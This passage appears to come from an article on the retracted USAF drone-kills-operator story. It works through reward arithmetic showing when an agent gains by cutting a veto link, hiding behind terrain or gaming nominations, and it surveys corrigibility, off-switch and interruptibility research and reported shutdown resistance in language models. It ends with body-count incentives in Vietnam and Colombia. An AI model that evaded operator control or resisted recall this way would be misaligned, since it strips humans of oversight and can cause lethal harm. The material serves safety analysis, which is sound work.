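Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he didn't think the episode could have happened as described, and that it was a stretch to treat the scenario as anything but fictional at the time. He said that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons "would have caught anything like this". His argument is stronger for weapons in service than for simulations, because a review can keep a dangerous design from reaching service but does not determine what an agent learns in a simulator beforehand.

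Paul Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous systems and now works at a Washington think tank, was also sceptical, but for a different reason. He told DefenseScoop that reinforcement learning agents often do surprising things, but rarely because they have some higher understanding and turn on their controllers. More often they take directions literally or find a hack in the reward, as a Tetris program did when it paused the game so that it would never lose. Scharre still called the story a good thought experiment, because he wants people in the military to anticipate such surprises. The two views are consistent, because a drone could kill its operator for points by hacking its reward, without any hostility.

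Other experts took the story as an argument for testing. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University, said her first reaction was "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation". Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon office for policy on emerging capabilities, thought the episode should increase confidence in the department because it showed officials thinking through hazards before running a simulation. However, Hamilton had said that the thought experiment came from outside the military, so the department can take credit only for discussing it.

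The philosopher Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, accepted that the simulation never took place and asked what would follow if it had. He argued that tests are meant to find such behaviour. A drone that fired on its operator would fail the Pentagon's review, and its engineers would have to fix it or abandon it. He worried that public outrage at every failure during development would lead companies to hide them. He gave the example of six F-22 fighters whose computers crashed in 2007 as they crossed the international date line. A manufacturer afraid to admit such a fault, he suggested, might simply keep the aircraft away from the date line.

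Wood is right that a failure in a simulator is useful to the people who build the weapon. But his argument depends on the tests being able to reveal the failure, and a simulator that represents the operator only as a yes-or-no signal would never show an attack on the operator. The engineers would have to suspect the behaviour first and then add the operator and the radio link as things the drone can hit. A thought experiment can give them a reason to do so.

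Campaigners against autonomous weapons drew a different lesson. Wood quotes critics who said, after the correction, that the case still showed an "urgent need for international law" to ensure meaningful human control. He replied that this was somewhat beside the point, because the drone in the story was under the control of an operator who could forbid its attacks. A rule requiring only an operator with a veto would have permitted this drone. But the drone could end the operator's control by killing the operator or destroying the tower, so the critics could reasonably deny that such control is meaningful. The disagreement is over what a rule should require, and an invented case can clarify that question even though it can't show how often weapons behave this way.

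### The story after the retraction

Shanahan told DefenseScoop that retracting a story is much harder than publishing one. He thought the story had still done damage despite the quick corrections, because it confirmed the worst fears of people who already distrusted the military with AI. An Instagram video posted on 2 June, the day of the society's correction, presented the story as fact, and PolitiFact rated the claim false on 5 June. TweakTown's headline *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* was still online in May 2026, although the article's first sentence makes clear that the killing was simulated. In November 2024, an article on the data science site Analytics Vidhya still described "a recent virtual test conducted by the US military". Both articles appear to be early reports that stayed online rather than attempts to revive the claim.

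Some later accounts included both the retraction and the claim that the scenario was plausible. Late in 2023, Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* said that the simulation never ran, but suggested that people had believed the story partly because it "might not actually be that far-fetched". Stratton and Kehrt reported the denial in The War Horse, a news site on military affairs, and added that Hamilton had not ruled out such a scenario.

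Hamilton has continued to speak publicly about military AI. Eddins introduced an interview with him in *At Altitude*, for the Air Force's *Airman Magazine*, by blaming films and social media for many preconceptions about AI in the military. In the second half of 2023 or later, Hamilton appeared on Behind the Wings, an aviation museum's podcast. According to the museum's summary, he said that a "Hollywood Bias" makes AI seem scarier than it is, and that AI is software and mathematics that must follow narrow rules set by people, with guardrails its programmers put in place. These remarks are more reassuring than his London talk, but they don't contradict his claim that the outcome was plausible. The drone in his story also followed the rules its trainers had set, and the guardrail they added protected the operator but not the tower.

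## Theory: when a mission reward gives a weapon reason to resist recall or veto

Hamilton's story depended on a scoring rule that gave the drone fewer points when the operator refused. Designers can easily write such a rule by accident, and simple arithmetic shows when avoiding a veto would raise the drone's score.

### Ten targets and a veto

Suppose a drone finds ten targets on a mission and earns 10 points for each one it destroys. It proposes each strike by radio and may proceed unless it receives a veto. The operator vetoes three strikes, so an obedient drone destroys seven targets and earns 70 points. If the drone instead cuts its radio link, it loses 5 points but receives no vetoes, so it destroys all ten targets and earns 100 − 5 = 95 points. Training that compares the two totals will favour cutting the link.

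In general, with N targets worth v points each, a veto rate q and a cost c of avoiding the veto, avoidance pays whenever

q × N × v > c.

Here the left side is 30 and the right side is 5. A more careful operator strengthens the incentive. If the operator vetoed only 2 percent of strikes, the drone would lose 2 points on average and do better to leave the link alone.

A 1,000-point penalty for harming the operator would deter the attack in Hamilton's story. But cutting a link harms nobody, so the drone would still earn 95 points by cutting it and 70 by obeying. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a single-author preprint, argues more generally that an agent whose goal includes human welfare has a reason not to destroy people, but may still gain by making them less likely to use their veto.

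With a further 30-point deduction for cutting the link, the drone would score higher by obeying, 70 points to 65. But it could fly behind a hill that blocks the signal. If the detour lowers its score by 4 points, it earns 96. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, object to such penalties because they leave the incentive to resist in place.

Rewarding vetoed targets removes the drone's incentive to cut the link. If a vetoed target also earns 10 points, obeying the operator earns 100 points and cutting the link earns 95. But the drone then earns 10 points for anything the operator rejects. If nominations carry no penalty and have no limit, it can nominate twenty farm tractors, have them all vetoed, and collect 200 points without firing.

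If every approved strike succeeds, capping nominations at ten and awarding 9 points per veto makes honest nominations score highest. They earn 97 points, while cutting the link earns 95 and nominating ten tractors earns 90. But if the targets are launchers that the drone hits only 30 percent of the time, as in the example of the six munitions, honest nominations earn 48 points and the tractors still earn 90.

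### How common the incentive is

The drone in this example avoids the veto because a veto lowers its score, and it would avoid an order ending the mission for the same reason. It does this without any instinct for survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point when he says "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned this informal argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Suppose, for example, that a drone can accept a recall, which leads to one outcome, or stay in the air, which lets it choose among three others. If four different rewards are assigned to these outcomes at random, recall gets the highest reward in a quarter of the possible assignments, and in the rest the best policy is to stay in the air. The theorem extends this counting to any finite environment with suitable symmetries, where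 most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown.

The theorem assumes an agent that chooses optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many other decision procedures, as long as changing a parameter can redirect them from one goal to another. The original paper also notes that an action that leaves the agent with more power is not always more likely to be optimal, because gaining power can be a detour.

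The main objection is that a result about most reward functions may not hold for any particular one. Engineers don't draw rewards at random, and they can choose one that rewards the drone for returning when recalled. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent may find power useful and still not do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. This is a good reply for agents with many goals, but a drone trained only to destroy targets has no such competing values. Clark also cites the philosopher Gallow, who found that agents with randomly selected desires are biased toward choices that leave them more choices later, but have no better than even odds of choosing survival.

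The theorem is more useful when nobody knows what goal training has produced. If we know the weapon's score, we can compare 95 with 70 directly and don't need the theorem.

### Making the agent indifferent

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or shut it down. In their model, the agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. It follows one utility function, U_N, if nobody presses the button, and another, U_S, if someone does. A utility function scores outcomes, much as a reward does. They prove that the agent will make some sacrifice to keep people from pressing the button if shutdown scores too low, or to make them press it if shutdown scores too high. An agent that can't reach the button itself might do deliberate harm to get its programmers to shut it down.

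The same concern applies to *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), which proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. The paper argues that the risk of the AI manipulating people into shutting it down is less serious than it looks. I expect the risk to be worse for an armed agent, which has more alarming ways to attract attention.

The remedy that Soares and colleagues examine comes from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. He imagined a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI then has reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. To remove that reason, the designers add a correction to the agent's utility whenever shutdown occurs:

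f = (expected U_N if nobody presses) − (expected U_S if somebody presses).

The agent then gets exactly as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. If the drone hits a launcher 30 percent of the time, a veto would earn it 3 points instead of 9 or 10. A veto on a tractor would earn it nothing, provided that hitting a tractor scores nothing. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not give up any reward, however small, to change the probability that someone presses the button.

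But an indifferent agent also won't give up any reward to keep the button working. Suppose the drone releases smaller drones and needs one second to load the recall code into each of them. The delay slightly reduces its reward, and the correction cancels any loss from a small drone that later ignores a recall, so the drone skips the step.

Indifference also gives the agent a reason to arrange its own recall after bad news. Suppose the target area is equally likely to hold ten targets or none, so flying there is worth 50 points on average. The correction depends on what the drone scores in missions that nobody recalls. If the drone can arrange a recall whenever the area is empty, it finds ten targets and scores 100 in every mission without a recall, so the correction gives recalled missions 100 points too. Soares and colleagues showed this with a coin toss and a small mechanical arm that presses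 the button on tails. They concluded that the shutdown problem was still open.

### Making the agent uncertain

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, take a different approach, in which a veto tells the agent something it wants to know. A robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. Acting is worth U to a human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to maximize the human's utility, but it doesn't know U. If it waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Therefore

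value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The right side is the value of the better alternative, acting at once or switching off.

Suppose a strike is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, the chance that the vehicle is an ambulance. Striking at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Waiting for the operator's decision is worth 7 on average, because the operator stops the bad strikes, so the robot has a reason to keep its off switch.

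This result holds only if the robot is uncertain and the human is fairly competent. If the operator makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than striking at once if e is below about 46 percent. But if the robot is 98 percent sure that the strike is good, striking at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so waiting is worse if the operator errs more than about 4 percent of the time. An operator with a few seconds to judge a blurred image could easily be that unreliable. A robot that is certain of U will defer only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

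If designers make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, it defers more readily but produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that the original paper's distributions of belief and human error are typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for arbitrary distributions and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. For weapons, a more basic problem is that the game assumes a robot with the same goals as the human. The ten-target drone maximizes points and has no uncertainty about them, so a veto loses it points and gives it no information about whether the strike was a good idea.

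In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources, even one whose goal is to serve the human, might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. A drone with a camera has such a source. Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty does not help if the designers made a mistake in how the agent learns what people want. Their example is an agent built to maximize people's internal satisfaction, which would investigate which drugs work best and resist attempts to stop it from drugging people.

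### Making the learning algorithm ignore interruptions

An agent might also never learn that interruptions reduce its reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person switches the robot off and carries it inside. A robot that learns from these interruptions will learn to favor sorting indoors. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite many interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again.

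Whether an agent has this property depends on how it estimates the value of an action. *Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adds the immediate reward to the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes that action. *Sarsa*, a related algorithm, instead uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes, including any that a human forces on it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, though a small change to Sarsa fixes this. In the ten-target case, a Q-learning drone would still value the mission at 100 points with the link intact and 95 with it cut, so it would leave the link alone even though vetoes limit its actual score to 70.

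The proof assumes a finite environment in which the agent can get from any situation to any other and tries every action in every situation infinitely many times. A real drone can't meet those conditions once it is shot down, though a simulated one can be restarted. The proof also requires that some interruptions fail to take effect during training, because an agent that is always stopped at the same point would never learn what lies beyond it. Most importantly, Orseau and Armstrong left open whether *policy-search* methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly to raise its total reward, can easily be given the same property.

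Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that whether an agent learns to resist being stopped depends on how it is trained. They trained agents in a small grid where a supervisor might stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning or a modified version of Sarsa left the switch alone. Agents trained with ordinary Sarsa or evolution strategies, a policy-search method, disabled it.

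Ignoring interruptions caused a problem in a second grid, which contained a bottle of whisky that made the agent's later movements erratic. The agents that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, because they ignored anything that changed their actions, including damage to themselves. In a third task, the supervisor first simulated what the agent would do and stopped it if it cheated in the simulation. Agents trained with evolution strategies learned to cheat only outside the simulation. That result is relevant to weapons testing, although it comes from an environment with only three situations.

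Even with Q-learning, the outcome depends on how the training record describes a strike that the drone proposed and the operator vetoed. If the drone is recorded as having held fire and received no reward, Q-learning has no reason to lower its estimate of the value of striking. If the drone is recorded as having chosen to strike and received no reward, Q-learning treats the veto as part of the environment. It then learns that strikes bring less reward while the link works, which again gives the drone a reason to cut the link. An engineer could choose how to record vetoed strikes without realizing that the choice affects whether the drone has reason to resist the veto.

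### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Thornley defines the *shutdown problem* as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem that motivates Thornley's solution. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the pressing. These include that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by working backwards from later choices, and that it cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself.

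Thornley proposes giving the agent *incomplete* preferences. An agent with complete preferences can compare any two outcomes, and either prefers one or counts them as equal. Thornley's agent has preferences between missions that end at the same time, but none between missions that end at different times. Lacking a preference is different from counting two missions as equal. If the agent counted a short mission and a long one as equal, adding one point to the long mission would make the agent prefer it. Thornley's agent still has no preference between them after the point is added.

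Suppose a recall may come after the fifth target or not at all, and that the agent still loses 5 points for cutting the link. If the mission ends after the fifth target, an agent that cut the link earns 45 points instead of 50. If the mission runs in full, it earns 95 instead of 100, so cutting the link is worse in both cases. Cutting the link makes a full mission more likely, but that gives the agent no reason to cut it, because the agent has no preference for full missions over short ones.

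Clark acknowledges that his argument assumes complete preferences, so it does not apply to an agent with incomplete ones. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining incomplete preferences with the kind of uncertainty in the off-switch game.

Thorstad's main objection is that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they reduce the agent's performance. For example, a weapon with no preference about when its mission ends might not spend fuel to avoid a missile, because being shot down also ends the mission early. Designers would have to separate the endings the agent should accept from those it should avoid, which brings back some of the specification problem. The proposal also fits recall better than veto. A veto on one target need not change when the mission ends, so designers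 would also have to give the agent no preference between missions with different numbers of vetoes.

### Which weapons could have the incentive

A weapon gains by resisting a veto or recall only if several conditions hold at once. The table shows whether they hold for a rule-based loitering munition, which circles an area until it finds a match or receives an abort command, and for a hypothetical learned planner that chooses routes and times for a group of armed drones.

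| Condition | Loitering munition with abort command | Learned mission planner |
|---|---|---|
| A veto or recall lowers its score | No, it has no score | Yes, if only destroyed targets earn points |
| It can choose actions that weaken the operator's control | No, unless someone wrote such a rule | Yes, if routes or timing affect the radio link |
| It can still strike when no order arrives | Depends on its rules | Depends on the rules for its drones |
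| Avoiding control costs less than obeying | Does not apply | Depends on the veto rate and the cost |
| Training or planning can discover the gain | No, it does neither | Yes, if its simulator or model includes vetoes and lost signals, and its algorithm takes them into account |
| It does not treat the order as evidence that the strike is bad | Does not apply | Yes, under an ordinary target score |

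The munition does not meet the first condition or most of the others. Its abort command can still fail because the signal is weak or arrives too late, but the munition gains nothing from the failure. Soares and colleagues likewise note that it is easy to make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. It becomes harder when the agent can consider ways to stop the command from working.

The planner could meet every condition without doing anything that looks like an attack on the operator. Suppose one route has good radio coverage and another passes behind a ridge and uses 5 points' worth of extra fuel. If the drones may strike without contact, the first route earns 70 points and the second earns 95. An engineer reviewing the second route might approve of it, since a ridge also hides aircraft from radar. To test whether the route is a response to radar or to the veto, the engineer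 could vary the veto rate in the simulator while keeping the enemy radars the same. If the planner picks the ridge more often when the operator vetoes more, the veto is influencing its routes.

A planner built on a language model might resist recall or veto for reasons other than its mission reward. Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests, though researchers dispute whether the cause was a tendency to avoid shutdown or only ambiguous instructions.

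Designers need to remove only one of the conditions. The simplest change is to require approval for each strike, so that the drone may not fire if it gets no reply. Cutting the link then leaves the drone with −5 points. But this makes the safeguard depend more on what the operator sees. The drone can still gain by influencing the operator's answer, for example by sending the camera angle from which a vehicle looks most like a launcher. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool an automatic filter that was supposed to block its bad actions.

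### When the link fails by itself

A radio link can also fail because of jamming, terrain or a broken antenna. Designers have to decide in advance what the weapon does when the link fails, and a bad choice can nullify the veto even if the weapon isn't gaming its reward.

Suppose the enemy jams the link from start to finish on 40 percent of missions. If the ten-target drone continues when it loses contact, it destroys all ten targets on a jammed mission, including the three that the operator would have vetoed. That averages 1.2 unwanted strikes per mission across all missions. A recall can't get through either, so headquarters can't stop the drone if a ceasefire begins after launch. The drone is following its instructions, but whoever wrote them treated silence as permission. The drone may receive no veto because the operator finds the strike acceptable, because the image never reached the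 operator, or because the veto never reached the drone.

If the drone returns or holds fire instead, it makes no unwanted strikes, but its wanted strikes fall from an average of 7 per mission to 4.2. The enemy can then protect its forces simply by jamming. Self-destruction has the same effect on strikes and also loses the drone each time. It keeps the drone out of enemy hands, but the explosion or debris may hurt people below. A drone in flight can't just switch off, so its designers must define what a safe shutdown is, a difficulty that Soares and colleagues raise about machines in the middle of a physical task.

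One compromise is for a drone that loses contact to complete only the strikes its operator had already approved, and to return after a fixed time if the link stays down. The drone can measure that time without a radio link. This preserves some of the mission, but an approval can become outdated within minutes if civilians arrive near the target. The US directive on autonomous weapons addresses when a system must end an engagement or ask its operator for further input.

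The rule for lost contact also determines whether a learned agent gains by cutting the link. Under "continue", the agent earns 95 points by cutting it. Under "return" or "hold fire", it loses 5 points, assuming it has not yet struck anything and gets no points for coming home. If the designers add a large bonus for bringing the drone back undamaged, "return" may give the agent a reason to cut the link, since it could collect the bonus without facing the enemy's defences.

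## Historical records: body counts in Vietnam and Colombia

The worked examples so far used hypothetical agents, but armies have also rewarded real people for raising a number. American units in Vietnam and Colombian brigades in the 2000s both earned credit for the enemies they reported killed. Units reported more dead than there were, passed off dead civilians as enemy fighters, and fought in ways that raised the body count without bringing victory closer.

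### Why attrition needed a count

In a war over territory, a map shows who is advancing. The United States instead wanted South Vietnam to become a stable non-communist state that could survive without massive American intervention. As Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, explain, this required reaching a "crossover point" at which the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the south, lost more people to death and defection than they recruited. Write D for deaths, F for defections and R for new recruits in a month. The insurgency shrinks when

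D + F > R.

Wearing an enemy down in this way is called *attrition*. American troops could raise D themselves and report it after each fight, but they could not observe R the same way because the Viet Cong recruited locally and out of sight.

An article on History News Network traces the American military's use of body counts to the later years of the Korean War, when neither army was taking much ground from the other. Gartner and Myers (1994), in *Body counts and "success" in the Vietnam and Korean Wars*, date the change to body counts in Korea to spring 1951. In both wars, commanders used enemy deaths to measure progress when they could no longer show it by gaining territory.

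Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, had used quantitative analysis to run the Ford Motor Company and wanted to run the war the same way. The body count was therefore one of many measures. According to Dell and Querubin, the Army also favoured days of large-scale operations, ammunition fired and the ratio of American to enemy deaths, while the Air Force favoured sorties flown and tons of bombs dropped. Several of these measured effort, which can rise whether or not the war is going well. The historian Gregory Daddis, whom Dell and Querubin cite, argues that the main failing was that commanders relied on summary statistics without working out what they implied about policy, rather than a lack of effort in collecting the data.

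In Vietnam, each unit that had fought reported a number of enemy dead, headquarters added up the reports, and senior officers judged the unit by its total. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020), a study mainly of Colombia, quotes the sociologist James William Gibson, who found that a high count was crucial for promotion and that many senior officers set "production quotas" for their units and compared them using credits and debits. Soldiers had smaller incentives, such as extra beer, lighter duty or, in one unit, three days at the beach for a confirmed kill.

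The obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) recounts that Kinnard once overheard a colonel tell a general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders weren't, implying that the colonel could be replaced. Not every commander applied this pressure. HistoryNet quotes General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, as saying that he did not know his division's body count and did not much care.

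### Inflated reports

In September 1974 Kinnard sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals. They had commanded in South Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, according to War Room, a journal of the US Army War College. More than a hundred replied. *Review of The War Managers (1977) by Douglas Kinnard* (Old Hickory's Weblog, 2007) gives the response rate as 64 percent, and the bookseller World of Books gives it as 67 percent.

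Kinnard later told the *Washington Post* that 61 percent had called the body count "grossly exaggerated". History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reports that nearly two-thirds of the generals agreed with a milder phrase from his book, "often inflated". Even if every general who did not reply thought the counts accurate, about two in five of the 173 would still have called them inflated. One respondent wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing their commands.

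The survey shows what senior officers believed, and they had no obvious reason to discredit numbers that they and their colleagues had reported. But it doesn't show how much the counts were inflated. By 1974 American forces had withdrawn, so hindsight may have affected the answers. The total may also have been closer to the truth than individual reports were, because air strikes and artillery killed some fighters whose bodies nobody could reach.

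One way to check a body count is to compare it with something harder to invent, such as captured weapons. From December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division carried out Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta. *A My Lai a Month*, by the historian Nick Turse, reports that the division claimed 10,899 enemy dead, against 267 Americans killed and 748 weapons captured. That is about one weapon for every fifteen claimed deaths, although the guerrillas were known to be well armed. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins* gives similar figures and notes that the ratio was later questioned by journalists and others, some of whom alleged a significant number of civilian deaths.

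The ratio alone does not show what happened. The division may have reported bodies that did not exist, or many of the dead may have been unarmed civilians. Survivors may also have carried weapons away. Troops on the ground may have been unable to search for weapons after attacks by the helicopter gunships and B-52 bombers that supported the operation, but then nobody could have counted the bodies carefully either.

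### Tactics that produced bodies

Even an accurate count of enemy fighters killed can distort how a war is fought if it changes which operations commanders choose. One general surveyed by Kinnard wrote that he shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to raise the count. A soldier quoted by Acemoglu and colleagues recalled that his unit's mission was to kill, not to win territory or seize positions.

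Such tactics may also raise R, the number of recruits, which the count leaves out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Viet Cong lose 100 people a month and recruit 90. Heavier firepower raises the losses to 130, but it also angers villagers, and recruitment rises to 140. The count improves by 30 percent, but the insurgency goes from shrinking by 10 people a month to growing by 10.

It is hard to establish whether firepower had this effect, because planners bombed places where the insurgency was already strong. Dell and Querubin addressed this problem by using the *Hamlet Evaluation System*, which rated the security of South Vietnamese hamlets. Starting in 1967, American advisers graded hamlets from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). After two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions, a consulting firm designed a new version that ran on a mainframe computer.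 Advisers and local officials answered 169 questions about each hamlet, some monthly and some quarterly.

The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and calculated a score for each group. It started by treating all five grades as equally likely and then updated the probabilities with each answer. As an invented example, suppose a group had only one question, whether armed insurgents had entered the hamlet. Suppose also that officers estimated the answer would be yes 5 percent of the time in an A hamlet and 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent of the time in B, C, D and E hamlets. If the answer is yes, the probability of an A is 5/135, or about 4 percent, and the probability of an E is 60/135, or about 44 percent. With A worth 5 points and E worth 1, the average weighted by these probabilities is 1.96, which the computer would round to 2, a D.

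The system then combined the rounded scores two or three at a time. When it combined two, it took their average and rounded down. Dell and Querubin give the example of a hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.49. These round to 5 and 4, which average 4.5, so the hamlet gets a B. If the second score were 4.5, both would round to 5 and the hamlet would get an A. The two cases are almost identical, but planners saw only the final grade, which they used as one factor in allocating bombing missions.

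For hamlets near a threshold, the grade was close to random, and those just above and just below had been similar before the computer assigned it. In the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery fire was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it, against an average of 28 percent. In 1969, when the computer calculated grades but nobody sent them to planners, falling below a threshold made no difference to later bombing. Dell and Querubin also found no evidence that the grade directly changed where ground troops, naval forces or aid teams went.

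They could therefore estimate the effect of the extra bombing. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the probability that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, in a sample where the average probability was 38 percent. These squads consisted of local people, so the increase did not come only from fighters moving in from elsewhere. Bombing also raised the probability of attacks on local forces, officials and civilians by 9 percentage points, and lowered the probability that local governments collected taxes by 25 points. Military records and surveys of villagers showed effects in the same direction.

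A hamlet that lost security because of bombing was then more likely to get a low grade the next quarter, which made further bombing more likely. This could happen without anyone falsifying anything. The people answering the questions never saw the unrounded scores and did not know the probabilities used to calculate them, and hamlets did not cluster suspiciously on one side of the thresholds.

The estimates apply to places that planners bombed because of a low grade. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever its grade, so the study cannot show whether those strikes worked. It also measures the effect of bombing, not of the body count. The Army's reliance on firepower connected the two, but removing the body count would not necessarily have changed that reliance.

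The same study also compared two neighboring military regions of South Vietnam, which bears more directly on the choice of measures. The Marine Corps commanded the northernmost region, and the Army commanded the one next to it. The Marines placed small units in villages, worked with local forces and built schools and roads, and they preferred measures that tracked this work. The Army concentrated on raids to find and destroy the enemy. Among hamlets close to the boundary, those on the Marine side suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks and were less likely to have Viet Cong present. People in the Marine region also thought better of the Americans and the South Vietnamese government.

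Hamlets on both sides had been similar before, but Dell and Querubin acknowledge that other differences between the two services may have contributed to the results. Each service also chose measures that suited how it already preferred to fight, and the Army had preferred firepower since the American Civil War. The comparison therefore supports the Marines' approach as a whole but can't isolate the effect of what each service measured.

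### Presenting civilians as guerrillas

The third failure was counting civilians as enemy dead. Soldiers in Vietnam had a rule of thumb that anyone dead and Vietnamese was Viet Cong. The rule let a unit count civilians it had killed for some other reason, and it could also make a unit less careful about whom it killed. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined the accusation that the body count had encouraged troops to break the rules on whom they could attack, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in it.

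Colombian soldiers went further and murdered civilians to report them as guerrillas. Colombians call these killings "false positives". They had happened before, but they increased enormously after Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002 and stepped up the war against left-wing guerrillas. Soldiers abducted people or lured them to remote places, killed them, put weapons on the bodies and reported a combat death. Some of the staging was careless. Investigators found one victim with his boots on the wrong feet and a weapon that nobody had fired.

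The rewards were partly informal. Units earned leave, medals and promotions for combat kills, and a soldier told a UN investigator that his comrades tried to earn leave when important holidays approached. In November 2005 a secret order, Directive 29, added a schedule of payments for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups. It was meant mainly for civilian informants but did not exclude soldiers, some of whom collected payments. The directive limited the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders but not for ordinary fighters. A superior did not have to authorize the operation beforehand, and intelligence produced afterwards could justify the killing.

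Estimates of the number of victims differ widely. Acemoglu and colleagues count 1,513 victims in 925 cases between 1988 and 2011, using records that a Jesuit research centre compiled from newspapers, clergy and other local sources. They consider this count conservative and cite a UN estimate of as many as 5,000 victims for the Uribe period. In 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court that Colombia created under its 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas, put the number at at least 6,402 between 2002 and 2008.

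The Jesuit centre's data are still useful for comparing periods and places, as long as the undercount was roughly similar across them. Acemoglu and colleagues treat 2003 to 2008 as the years when the rewards were in force. The table gives averages per municipality per year.

| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents of false positives | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Civilians killed in them | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
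| Incidents in which government forces killed real rebels | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.058 |
| Real rebels killed | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |

False positives rose thirteenfold while the number of incidents involving real rebels hardly changed. If the murdered civilians had been accidental victims of heavier fighting, the two should have risen together. But much else changed in these years. The guerrillas withdrew to remoter areas, and the armed forces grew from about 160,000 soldiers in 2002 to almost three times that number by 2010.

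Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also compared municipalities. They extended Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of effort divided among tasks, so that a commander's measured performance is

q_T + α q_F,

where q_T reflects real rebels killed, q_F reflects civilians killed, and α, between 0 and 1, is how easily the second can pass for the first. Weak local courts raise α. The model predicts more false positives where courts are weak and where commanders have most to gain from promotion. The army's growth had left it short of generals, so it put colonels in charge of some brigades, and the step from colonel to general was the hardest in an officer's career.

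Both predictions held in data from 893 municipalities. While the rewards were in place, false positives rose more where colonels commanded a larger share of the brigades and where courts were weaker, which the study measured by complaints against judicial officials. Killings of real rebels did not rise more where courts were weaker, which supports the view that soldiers were killing civilians deliberately. Where colonels commanded a larger share of the brigades, security did not clearly improve and the courts got worse.

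Differences between municipalities explain only part of the total number of false positives. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that replacing every colonel with a general would have reduced false positives by about 6.5 percent, and that bringing every municipality's courts up to the best level would have reduced them by about 10 percent. Neither change would have greatly affected the number of real rebels killed. The researchers do not present these estimates as proof of cause. They suspect the rewards themselves had a much larger effect, but the rewards applied to the whole country at once, so comparing municipalities cannot measure it.

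Colonel Borja, a Colombian officer who confessed to 57 false positives, said that his superior, Colonel Peña, wanted their brigade to top the army's list of rebels killed. He said Peña set killing goals and advised subordinates on claiming rewards. Officers who missed their quota had to leave. A general who later took over the brigade investigated the reports and dismissed Borja, and the number of killings the brigade reported fell from 181 a year to 60.

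False positives became rare nationwide after 2008, when journalists reported that soldiers had abducted and killed 22 men from Soacha, a town near Bogotá. The government changed the directive, removed senior officers and created a special unit of prosecutors. False positives remained rare even though colonels commanded more brigades than before.

### When enemy losses are worth counting

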